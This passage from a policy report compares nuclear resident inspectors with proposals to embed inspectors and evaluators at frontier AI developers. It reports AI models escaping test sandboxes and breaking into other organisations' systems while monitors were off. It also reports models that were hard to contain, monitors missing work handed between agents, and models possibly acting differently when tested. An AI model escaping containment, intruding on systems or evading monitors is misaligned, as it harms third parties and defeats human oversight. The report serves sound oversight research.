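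GAO doubted that filling the vacancies would have been enough. Plant staff typically write several hundred problem reports a month, and inspectors can follow up on only a few. A third resident might have read the same report and also assumed that the plant would clean the head.

### Where the failure lay

The inspectors at Davis-Besse seem to have missed the corrosion more because they lacked knowledge than because they lacked time. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had received training in boric acid corrosion or in the kind of cracking that affected the nozzles. Two residents in a row arrived at the plant before the NRC had certified them as inspectors, though both qualified later.

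The NRC as a whole had much more information. In 1987 an industry study found that concentrated boric acid could eat away as much as four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through the head at Davis-Besse in about 20 months. But few people at the agency were aware of such results. In 1993 the NRC agreed with the industry that plants would notice this kind of corrosion long before it became dangerous. France, meanwhile, began requiring extensive inspections of the nozzles, and Japan replaced the heads it considered most vulnerable.

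The residents had seen the rust but did not know what it meant, and their observations never reached a specialist who did. The branch chief who supervised them had written about the leakage and its effects in his daily log for about three years. He said he usually raised such matters at the region's morning meeting, but most senior managers did not remember hearing about them. A different part of the regional office oversaw the inspection of the head in 2000, and the branch chief responsible told the Inspector General that he had not known about the leakage.

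In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004), the NRC's Inspector General, put most of the blame on this lack of communication. He agreed with the agency's managers that Davis-Besse was an "institutional failure", and thought better-informed inspectors would have recognized what the report on the deposits meant.

He may have been too confident about that. An inspector who knew about the corrosion would still have had to read the full report among hundreds of others. In February 2001 an NRC team examining how the plant fixed its problems screened a list of short summaries. The summary of this report mentioned boric acid leaking from holes around the head, but not its color or quantity. Nobody had suggested that the team look at the leakage, and it did not select the report.

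The new Reactor Oversight Process may have made matters worse. It began in April 2000, during the shutdown, and the residents had to spend time learning it. One resident thought it did not cover signs such as the clogged filters, but the task force disagreed. Under the new rules, inspectors also left less important problems out of their reports, so the leakage no longer appeared in the public record, though it continued. Davis-Besse received nothing worse than Green ratings until workers found the hole.

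In autumn 2001 the NRC drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by 31 December so that FirstEnergy could inspect the nozzles. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, and NRC headquarters made another questionable decision when it settled for 16 February. GAO concluded that the way the NRC reached this decision lacked credibility. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC an account of its earlier inspections that did not match its own videotapes.

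The compromise let the reactor run for about seven more weeks, which was a serious risk if the head might have failed within another two months of operation. But the failure to follow up on the deposits did far more to let the hole grow, because it delayed the discovery by nearly two years. A resident could have prevented that delay, and only needed to be suspicious enough to send the photographs to someone who understood corrosion.

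This supports GAO's 1979 warning that the NRC should not deplete its regional specialists, whom GAO called "vital," as it added residents.

### What changed afterwards

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and made 51 recommendations. Senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The task force wanted the NRC to:

- train inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion and the cracking of nozzles
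- inspect plants' programs for controlling such corrosion periodically (the NRC had used its old procedure at only 15 reactors in ten years, and canceled it in 2001)
- give residents better guidance on pursuing problems they notice on their daily rounds
- keep track of how many residents' posts were empty
- make sure that regional managers visited the plants.

In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed for the NRC staff that the agency needed to get better at finding such problems. Bell replied that the agency's plans dealt mainly with boric acid and did not fix the underlying failure to pass on information. This was a fair criticism, because training inspectors to recognize boric acid helps with the next corroded head, but the next serious problem may be something else that only a few specialists understand. The NRC was less receptive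 to GAO, writing to the auditors that their draft report did not give a balanced picture of the agency's actions (NRC 2004).

The shutdown lasted two years and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including replacement electricity. The company replaced the reactor vessel head and the plant's managers. The NRC let the reactor restart in March 2004 on condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years. By 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had corrected the organizational problems.

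### Millstone and Diablo Canyon

Before Davis-Besse, the NRC had already had to ask why its inspectors missed problems at other plants. The task force also examined the agency's reviews of those earlier cases, including Millstone in Connecticut, one of the first eight sites the NRC chose for resident inspectors.

In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Millstone's owner, complained that one of the plant's reactors was moving all its fuel into a storage pool during refueling, contrary to its licensing documents. The resident inspectors almost certainly knew that refueling was going on. It was harder to compare an everyday practice with what the license allowed, and it took an employee to press the point. More hours in the plant would not necessarily have helped, because the evidence was in the documents, and direct verification works only if inspectors also know what should be happening.

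At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, inspectors missed a corroded pipe because they did not go and look at it. In July 2020, a plant operator saw water dripping from the pipe in Unit 2's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies backup water to cool the reactor. Damaged insulation had let in moisture, and corrosion had made a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide. The plant had to keep the reactor shut down for eight days.

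Three months earlier, NRC inspectors had reported a complete walkdown of the system, an in-person check of all of it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022) compared that report with the plant's electronic door records and found that nobody from the NRC had entered the area where the pipe later leaked. Inspectors had spent about seven minutes in the matching area of Unit 1 and a combined total of about five hours on both units' systems, although the procedure allowed 12 hours for a complete walkdown.

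One NRC official thought the inspector had probably relied on documents and on memories of earlier walkdowns. Another said it was not acceptable for an inspector to say, "I've been in there 100 times." An inspector who has walked past the same pipes for years may see no need to look again, even without any fondness for the licensee. The pandemic may also explain some of the short hours.

A visit might not have prevented the leak. Some officials said the insulation looked merely dented and nobody could have seen the corrosion underneath. Inspectors had no training in recognizing damaged insulation, which again recalls Davis-Besse. The NRC rated its one finding about the leak as having very low safety significance. But the inspection report was wrong, and the residents' supervisors had no easy way to know. A senior official said he trusted inspectors' reports unless he had reason to question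 their integrity. The Inspector General found the error by checking the door records, which supervisors could also check from time to time.

### The battery at Dresden

In October 2026 the NRC began a special inspection at Dresden, a two-reactor plant in Illinois. Newsroom America's *NRC Launches Special Inspection at Dresden Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reports that workers had found a corroded battery connection that broke during maintenance. The battery is part of a backup power system for equipment that helps shut a reactor down safely. The NRC said the fault had not affected public health and safety. It sent two inspectors because routine checks had missed the damage and because other plants have had similar battery problems.

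The NRC said its team would examine whether "the plant's regular inspections" should have found the corrosion sooner. Those inspections appear to have been Constellation Energy's, since the company owns the plant and is responsible for testing and maintaining its batteries. The NRC has not said whether Dresden's resident inspectors had looked at this battery, and they may have had no reason to. The Union of Concerned Scientists once estimated that the NRC checks about 5 percent of what goes on at plants in a year, according to The Nation.

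The case is therefore weak evidence against the residents, but it is relevant to how far the NRC can rely on licensees to inspect themselves. The team will also consider whether other plants could have the same problem, which Dresden's residents could not determine from their own site.

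## Who wants resident inspectors at AI developers, and what access do outsiders have now?

Several researchers and advocacy groups want outsiders to work inside frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of them cite the NRC's resident inspectors as a precedent. They disagree about whether the outsiders should be government officials and whether anyone needs to be stationed at the company. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, have started letting private evaluators in, on terms the companies negotiate.

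### Why testing at release may come too late

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models remotely, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that this misses risks that arise inside the company. Developers use their best models to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. Many of these models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and they may have fewer restrictions than the versions customers get. Outsiders might never test a model that the company doesn't release.

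In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on those tests. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its models got into other organizations' systems during security tests, and news reports in August described a similar case at Meta. A check just before release would probably have come too late for any of these incidents, because they happened during the developers' own testing. An inspector at OpenAI could have asked why the monitors were off, but only if the inspector knew to look at those tests.

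Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held far more powerful models than they had released, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release the strongest ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would exempt them from any test tied to release. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

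Outsiders have no good way to check what these employees said, which is a reason to be cautious about the story and also much of the argument for inspectors.

### Proposals for government supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise AI developers roughly as they supervise banks. He defines supervision as two powers combined. Officials can gather non-public information without opening a formal investigation, for example by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at all levels. They can then use their own judgment about how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product.

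Wills would ban developers from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. At first, officials would mostly read regular reports and spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model's release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), also proposes letting them undo a deployment. The NRC has strong powers over reactors too, but its resident inspectors can only advise.

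Wills prefers supervision to detailed rules because AI changes so quickly that the rules might soon be out of date. Supervisors would hear about new capabilities before the public did, and could see how developers use AI internally. Wills admits that officials might take on too many other issues, become a target for hackers who want the companies' secrets, or defer to companies that could offer them much higher salaries. Wills does not think any of these problems is serious enough to rule supervision out.

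Michael Bennett builds on Wills's work and argues for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which each developer would have its own supervisors instead of being examined at set intervals. Bennett argues that companies learn to game predictable checks, that outsiders need a long time to understand complicated firms, and that safety can deteriorate between scheduled reviews. Such supervision is expensive, but Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, which makes the cost manageable.

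Bennett thinks people overestimate the importance of having the inspector's office at the plant. Nuclear inspectors have to be on site because they inspect physical equipment, but supervisors of an AI developer could do most of their work remotely, as some bank regulators do. A possible exception is close study of a model's inner workings, which Bennett thinks should probably happen at the developer's offices so that supervisors never need to take a copy of the model away.

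In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes a standing team of federal officials, modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks, to examine each developer's safety practices. Other officials would test the models. ARI wants both because a test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an examination can show that the company never ran the test.

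ARI's plan would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It would also let senior officials halt the development, internal use or release of a dangerous model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The plan calls for continuous examination but does not require the examiners to have offices at the companies. Congress is weighing many measures, according to ARI, but has not passed a law putting federal staff inside AI developers.

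### Who else cites the reactor program?

Charnock and colleagues mention the NRC's resident inspectors, along with federal inspectors at slaughterhouses and banks, but they propose assessors from independent organizations instead of the government. A developer would give the assessors access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The assessors would stay continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. Charnock and colleagues would later add a government body as a last resort.

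Charnock and colleagues consider being on site more important than Bennett does. Assessors on site can follow up an odd answer at once, attend meetings and hear things that nobody has written down. The company can also give assessors a laptop it controls, which may be safer than sending passwords and sensitive data over the internet. Charnock and colleagues accept that long-term closeness could weaken the assessors' independence, and suggest that the assessors' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

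*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites NRC resident inspectors for a different purpose, enforcing an agreement that would restrict some kinds of AI research. An AI system would screen all the code at high-risk organizations and, to protect trade secrets, might tell human inspectors only whether it found restricted research. Inspectors would still have to make sure the screening happened every time and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI system.

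*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, found that researchers had studied the NRC's structure and powers as a possible model for AI regulation and were generally optimistic about borrowing from such agencies. Resident inspectors are only one part of what the NRC does, so this optimism does not amount to an endorsement of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centers and chip factories as feasible now but labor-intensive. It also describes a four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues devised for AI audits. The highest level, which they did not think was feasible yet, includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring designed to catch a developer that is actively deceiving its auditors. A government could therefore send inspectors to an AI developer now, but they might not be able to tell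 whether the company was hiding something.

### What can officials demand now?

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the developers, and neither has a right of entry like the NRC's right to enter nuclear plants. American developers may have less choice than these agreements suggest, because ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified. Officials do not learn what a company is doing with a model in the meantime just by blocking its release.

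The European Union has more formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The act does not provide for stationing anyone at a developer.

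Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks. Charnock and colleagues describe two of these laws. California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its law.

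California's rule covers models that the public cannot use, but state officials get a summary of the company's own assessment. The NRC's regional inspectors of the 1970s were in a stronger position because they read the original records and could visit the plant. Illinois adds an independent audit, though the developer chooses and hires the auditor.

### What have Anthropic and OpenAI allowed?

Outsiders have gained much deeper access through voluntary agreements than through these laws. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting evaluators and giving them desks, company laptops and "ongoing access". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according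 to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The two companies had already tried this on a small scale with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The table lists the early assessments and one that OpenAI agreed to in November.

| Period in 2026 | Developer | Outsiders | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR employee | 3 weeks | Monitoring of AI agents inside the company |
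| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | 6 days | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August to October | Anthropic | METR, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | 11 weeks | How much AI is speeding up AI research |
| Agreed in November | OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research | 4 months | Whether models could covertly work against the company |

During the March visit, the METR employee discovered that Anthropic's monitors were missing work that its AI agents handed to other agents. Anthropic fixed this in less than 24 hours.

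The investigation at OpenAI was harder. OpenAI and the evaluators extended the planned site visit from two days to six so that the evaluators could clear up questions about the data. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

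### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about 27 person-weeks. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free for the assessment.

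*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and equipment at Anthropic. The company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access, two months after the assessment started, so METR may have done much of the work on narrower terms. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

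METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate came partly from an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the multiple fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

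Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the assessment states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

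Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But the same reason applies to a great deal of other information, since much of the best evidence about risk at an AI developer is also commercially sensitive. Amodei has proposed that developers be allowed to redact commercially sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable.

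Even so, the public learned something from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the version it shared privately with METR, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but said a figure above two was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

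The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The review may have influenced that decision, although Anthropic did not attribute it to METR.

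### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argued that they fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

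The agreements limit what the evaluators study and what they can publish. METR may set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single large training run. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

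The arrangement with Goodfire is less like an inspection, because an inspector is supposed to be independent of the company. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. This work may still be very useful, but Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

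### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who talk to employees also need those employees to feel free to talk. On 9 October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

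OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

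Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Both sides may be partly right, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The dispute shows that a developer can invite evaluators in without settling what staff may tell them. A federal regulation protects nuclear plant workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements with AI developers preserve whistleblowers' legal rights and protect evaluators who report serious concerns from retaliation.

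### Other ways to oversee developers

Private assessors approved by the government could do the inspecting. They may be easier to recruit than officials, since governments are often unwilling to match the industry's salaries. One proposal would let developers opt in to oversight by government-authorized private bodies. Developers that met a higher standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost and methods, which might improve inspection but might also tempt developers to pick the most lenient body. The proposal includes safeguards against this.

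ARI proposes bringing in private assessors gradually because it thinks no healthy market for them exists yet. At first, government officials would do all the examinations. Later, the government and an assessor chosen by the developer would both examine each area of risk. Eventually, a second assessor, assigned by the government, could take over most of the government's share. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Good examination results would not protect developers from lawsuits.

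A less intrusive approach is to make developers report more. ARI wants them to file confidential figures every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, including how much computing power they devote to autonomous work and how much of its output humans check. They would have to report any major change within four business days. Officials would regularly get information they now rarely see, but they would be relying on the developers' own figures, much as the NRC relied on licensees' records before 1978. ARI therefore combines the filings with examinations and penalties for knowingly false statements.

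Governments could also test models before release, and Amodei proposed making this mandatory in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Government testers can compare models from several developers without spending all year at any of them. But they would miss the period when only the company is using a model, unless the law also required a test before internal use. ARI's definition of deployment includes internal use for this reason.

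Others oppose any new regulation of developers, or want the government to regulate how people use AI instead. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). If the law covered only uses, such as medical advice or hiring, officials would have little reason to enter an AI developer's offices. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating the large developers themselves, which would fit better with inspection.

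Wills lists drawbacks that give opponents some of their best arguments. Supervisors with broad discretion might hold back useful inventions, treat companies unfairly or leave them unsure how to comply. Wills concedes that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, but thinks this favors supervision, because officials can watch for danger without imposing strict rules in advance. The break-ins during testing in 2026 made one of those risks less speculative, though they fell far short of a catastrophe.

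## Would the reactor model work at an AI developer?

An inspector at an AI developer could do much of what a resident inspector does at a nuclear plant, such as sitting in on meetings, reading the log of problems, questioning staff and checking that safety measures work as the company says. Acting on the results would be harder, because a nuclear inspector relies on rules, specialists and legal powers that AI mostly lacks.

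| Feature | What it does at a reactor | Closest counterpart in AI | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | Puts everything within walking distance | Offices, with the computers elsewhere | Access to the company's internal systems |
| Written requirements | Tell the inspector what should be happening | Developers' own safety frameworks | A legal duty to follow them, and comparison with other developers |
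| License | Lets the NRC shut a plant down | None in the United States | Power to halt training, release or internal use |
| Agreed measures of risk | Separate serious problems from trivial ones | Test scores, without agreed limits | Specialists' judgment, with written reasons |
| Regional specialists | Handle what the resident does not understand | Government testers and private evaluators | A central team that serves every inspector |
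| Trained people | Fill the posts | Mostly developers' current or former staff | Better pay and a training program |
| Stable technology | Keeps an inspector's knowledge useful for years | Very little | Knowledge of the company's people and procedures |

### A site, rules and a license

A resident at a nuclear plant can walk from the control room to a leaking pump in minutes. An AI developer's staff may work in one city while its models train and run in several others, sometimes in data centers that belong to another company. An inspector who visited one of these data centers would see rows of machines and learn little about what they were computing. Access to the company's internal systems, which hold its code, test results and logs, matters more. If the law covered the developer as a whole, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, inspectors could keep that access when work moved from one data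 center to another.

Inspectors also need a standard against which to judge the company's conduct. They could check whether a developer keeps the promises in its safety framework, but a company that writes its own rules can make them vague or loosen them when they become inconvenient. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds this weakness in a federal plan that OpenAI proposed in June. The plan's annual audits would test whether a developer had followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete.

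Bank supervisors have a partial solution. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which in 2016 oversaw 12 of the 16 financial companies the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. The law lets supervisors act against "unsafe or unsound" practices as well as violations of specific rules, and examiners can compare each firm with its peers. If four AI developers ran monitors during security tests and a fifth did not, an inspector with similar powers could demand an explanation even if no rule required monitors.

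A nuclear resident can only advise, but licensees have more reason to listen because the NRC can order a plant to shut down. American AI developers do not need a license. GovAI's 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that they might eventually need one, and developers now disagree about how much power the government should have. According to Khan, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Under that plan, a company might release a model even after an inspector reported a serious problem. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

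### Starting without good measures

The NRC grades most equipment problems by how much they raise the yearly chance of core damage. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI developer. Khan notes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. An inspector who found a monitoring system switched off could report that this was bad but could not say how much it raised the chance of a disaster.

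The NRC also had trouble measuring risk at first. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, trace its method for estimating risk to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chances of core damage, a radiation release, and illness or death among people exposed. The study used uncertain data on equipment failures and overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and aging parts. The NRC moved away from it in 1979. When the commissioners approved resident inspectors in 1977, their best measure of risk was two years old and controversial, and they did not adopt the color ratings until 2000. A regulator can start inspecting before it can measure risk well, but the first residents had detailed engineering requirements to check, which AI inspectors would lack.

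Good measures matter more when a regulator has to decide how much inspection is enough. When the NRC cut inspections this year, it could at least cite the plants' record since 2000. AI developers have no comparable record. If an inspector found few problems at one of them in a year, the regulator would not know whether the company was safe or the inspector was looking in the wrong places.

### What could an inspector verify directly?

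An inspector at an AI developer could watch little in the way a resident inspector watches a pump test, because most of what they could see would be records produced by the company's own computers. It therefore matters whether the inspector relies on a summary the company prepared, or instead chooses and retrieves the original records or runs a test.

| Subject | What the company might report | What the inspector could do |
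|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The computing power used for each model | Compare the report with records of computing jobs, and look for runs that nobody reported |
| Internal deployment | Who may use a new model, and for what | Check the permissions in force, try a forbidden action, and read a sample of the model's work |
| Safety tests | A score and a short description | Rerun some of the tests and read the transcripts |
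| Monitoring logs | The number of alerts and how staff responded | Plant a harmless imitation of bad behavior and see whether the monitor notices |

The last check may be the most valuable. When OpenAI left its monitors off before the Hugging Face break-in, a report on the number of alerts would have looked reassuring because the monitors could not raise any. An inspector who planted false alarms in a random selection of the company's tests might have discovered that the monitors were off when no alerts followed.

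Other parts of the resident's routine would need less adaptation. An inspector could read a developer's incident reports every morning, as nuclear residents read the plant's problem log, and attend the meetings where managers decide whether a model is ready for use. New York Fed supervisors often ask several people at a bank the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They also ask managers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An AI inspector could ask this about a model's release without being an expert in machine learning, but might need that expertise to recognize a bad answer.

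### Rerunning a safety test

Suppose a developer gives a model 2,000 tasks designed to elicit misuse of its computer access. The developer reports that the model misused its access in 20 of them, or 1 percent, and that this rate is low enough for employees to start using the model.

Nuclear inspectors already have a routine for something similar. When a licensee tests a new reactor's systems, according to Volgenau, they review how it manages the tests, judge whether selected procedures make technical sense, witness some of the tests and check the results against the plan. An inspector at the AI developer could proceed like this:

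1. Confirm that the model the company tested is the one employees will use, with the same tools and safeguards.
2. Collect the full list of tasks and the original transcripts before revealing which tasks will be in the sample.
3. Choose 200 tasks at random and watch the company run them again.
4. Grade the new transcripts, and regrade the old ones for the same tasks, without seeing the company's grades.
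5. Compare the results and ask about any differences.

A model may act differently each time it attempts a task, so the inspector should look for a similar overall rate and not for identical results. If the true rate is 1 percent, 200 tasks should produce about two failures. The inspector might decide beforehand to investigate if there are six or more. Treating the reruns as independent, the chances are:

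| True failure rate | Expected failures in 200 tasks | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 2% | 4 | 21% |
| 5% | 10 | 94% |

The sample would probably reveal a failure rate five times the reported one but would usually miss one that was only double. Rerunning all 2,000 tasks would catch the doubling more than nine times in ten, with about the same risk of a false alarm. An AI inspector can repeat tests more easily than a nuclear inspector can, because rerunning a software test may take only some computing time, while no operator would shut down a reactor ten times for an inspection.

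A matching result would show that the company had reported the test honestly, but the test itself could still be poor. The tasks might be too easy, or the model might behave well because it recognizes that someone is testing it. The company might also have run several versions of the test and reported only the best one. The inspector could look for signs of this in the records of computing jobs.

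The inspector should read the failures as well as count them, because a model that deletes the wrong file and a model that tries to hide its actions might each count as one failure. The resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw rust but did not know what it meant. A generalist could easily make the same mistake with a strange transcript, so the inspector would need a specialist to send such transcripts to.

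### Lessons from the banks

Large banks resemble AI developers more closely than reactors do. Banks work in many places, keep most of their records on computers, guard their secrets and can hire away the people who examine them.

The New York Fed gave each of the largest firms its own team. In 2014 these teams had between 8 and 21 people, with an average of 12. The Fed also assigned about nine specialists in subjects such as credit or liquidity to the average firm, bringing the total to about 21. The specialists used to move between firms as projects required. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Fed increased the share who spent at least two thirds of their time on one firm from less than 5 percent to more than 30 percent.

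As the New York Fed assigned more people to individual firms, it also moved them out of the firms' offices. Its dedicated teams had spent roughly 90 percent of their hours on site in the previous decade, but only about 55 percent in 2014. Examiners could now access a bank's systems remotely, and the Fed thought they would share more information and be more independent if they worked together in its own offices.

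The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, considered the same change. In 2013 a team of current and former regulators, mostly from abroad, advised the OCC to move its resident examiners into shared offices. Jonathan Fiechter, who led the review, said this would keep them from becoming "too isolated in their assigned banks" (American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*). Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision* reports that the OCC then planned to station fewer people at big banks and have its top experts study risks across the industry.

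In 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker and the new head of the OCC, canceled the move in his second week. American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site* reports that he called the move impractical and said that other reforms, such as regular rotation, already guarded against capture. The agency's risk committee did not formally analyze the decision. The two regulators reached opposite conclusions about working on site, and neither seems to have measured whether working there made examiners more lenient.

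### Can anyone tell whether an examiner has been captured?

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined how well the OCC protected itself against regulatory capture. GAO interviewed 69 OCC supervisory staff and read the working papers of three examinations. In two of the three, examiners had proposed formal criticisms that never reached the bank, and the papers did not record how the team had decided to drop them. OCC policy required staff to delete earlier drafts, so when one letter to a bank went through nine versions, the first eight were not kept.

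The OCC also did not require examiners to keep notes of their meetings with banks, even when the discussion affected a decision. Six of the 69 said some senior managers preferred to deal with a bank themselves and might not tell the examiners what they had discussed.

GAO did not show that anyone at the OCC had favored a bank, and three examinations are a small sample. But the records would have made any favoritism hard to prove. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations and argued that writing up internal discussions would leave less time for supervision. That is a fair concern about long write-ups, but a short note on why a team dropped a finding would take a few minutes. An AI regulator could require such notes from the start. They would also address a weakness at the NRC, which keeps no count of the problems its residents decide are minor.

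Rotation is an incomplete safeguard in bank supervision too. The OCC moved the heads of its large-bank teams every five years, but its rotation rules covered only 23 percent of the staff who worked on large banks. The New York Fed applied a five-year limit to everyone on its dedicated teams, but team heads stayed an average of 2.3 years, so the limit probably affected few of them.

Regulatory capture is a serious objection to putting inspectors at AI developers, and nuclear and bank regulators have found only partial remedies. If inspectors had to give written reasons for dropping findings, and specialists from outside the company were available, someone else could at least check the inspectors' judgment. Keeping inspectors out of the building would reduce friendships with employees, but inspectors could still hope for a job at the company.

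### How many people would it take?

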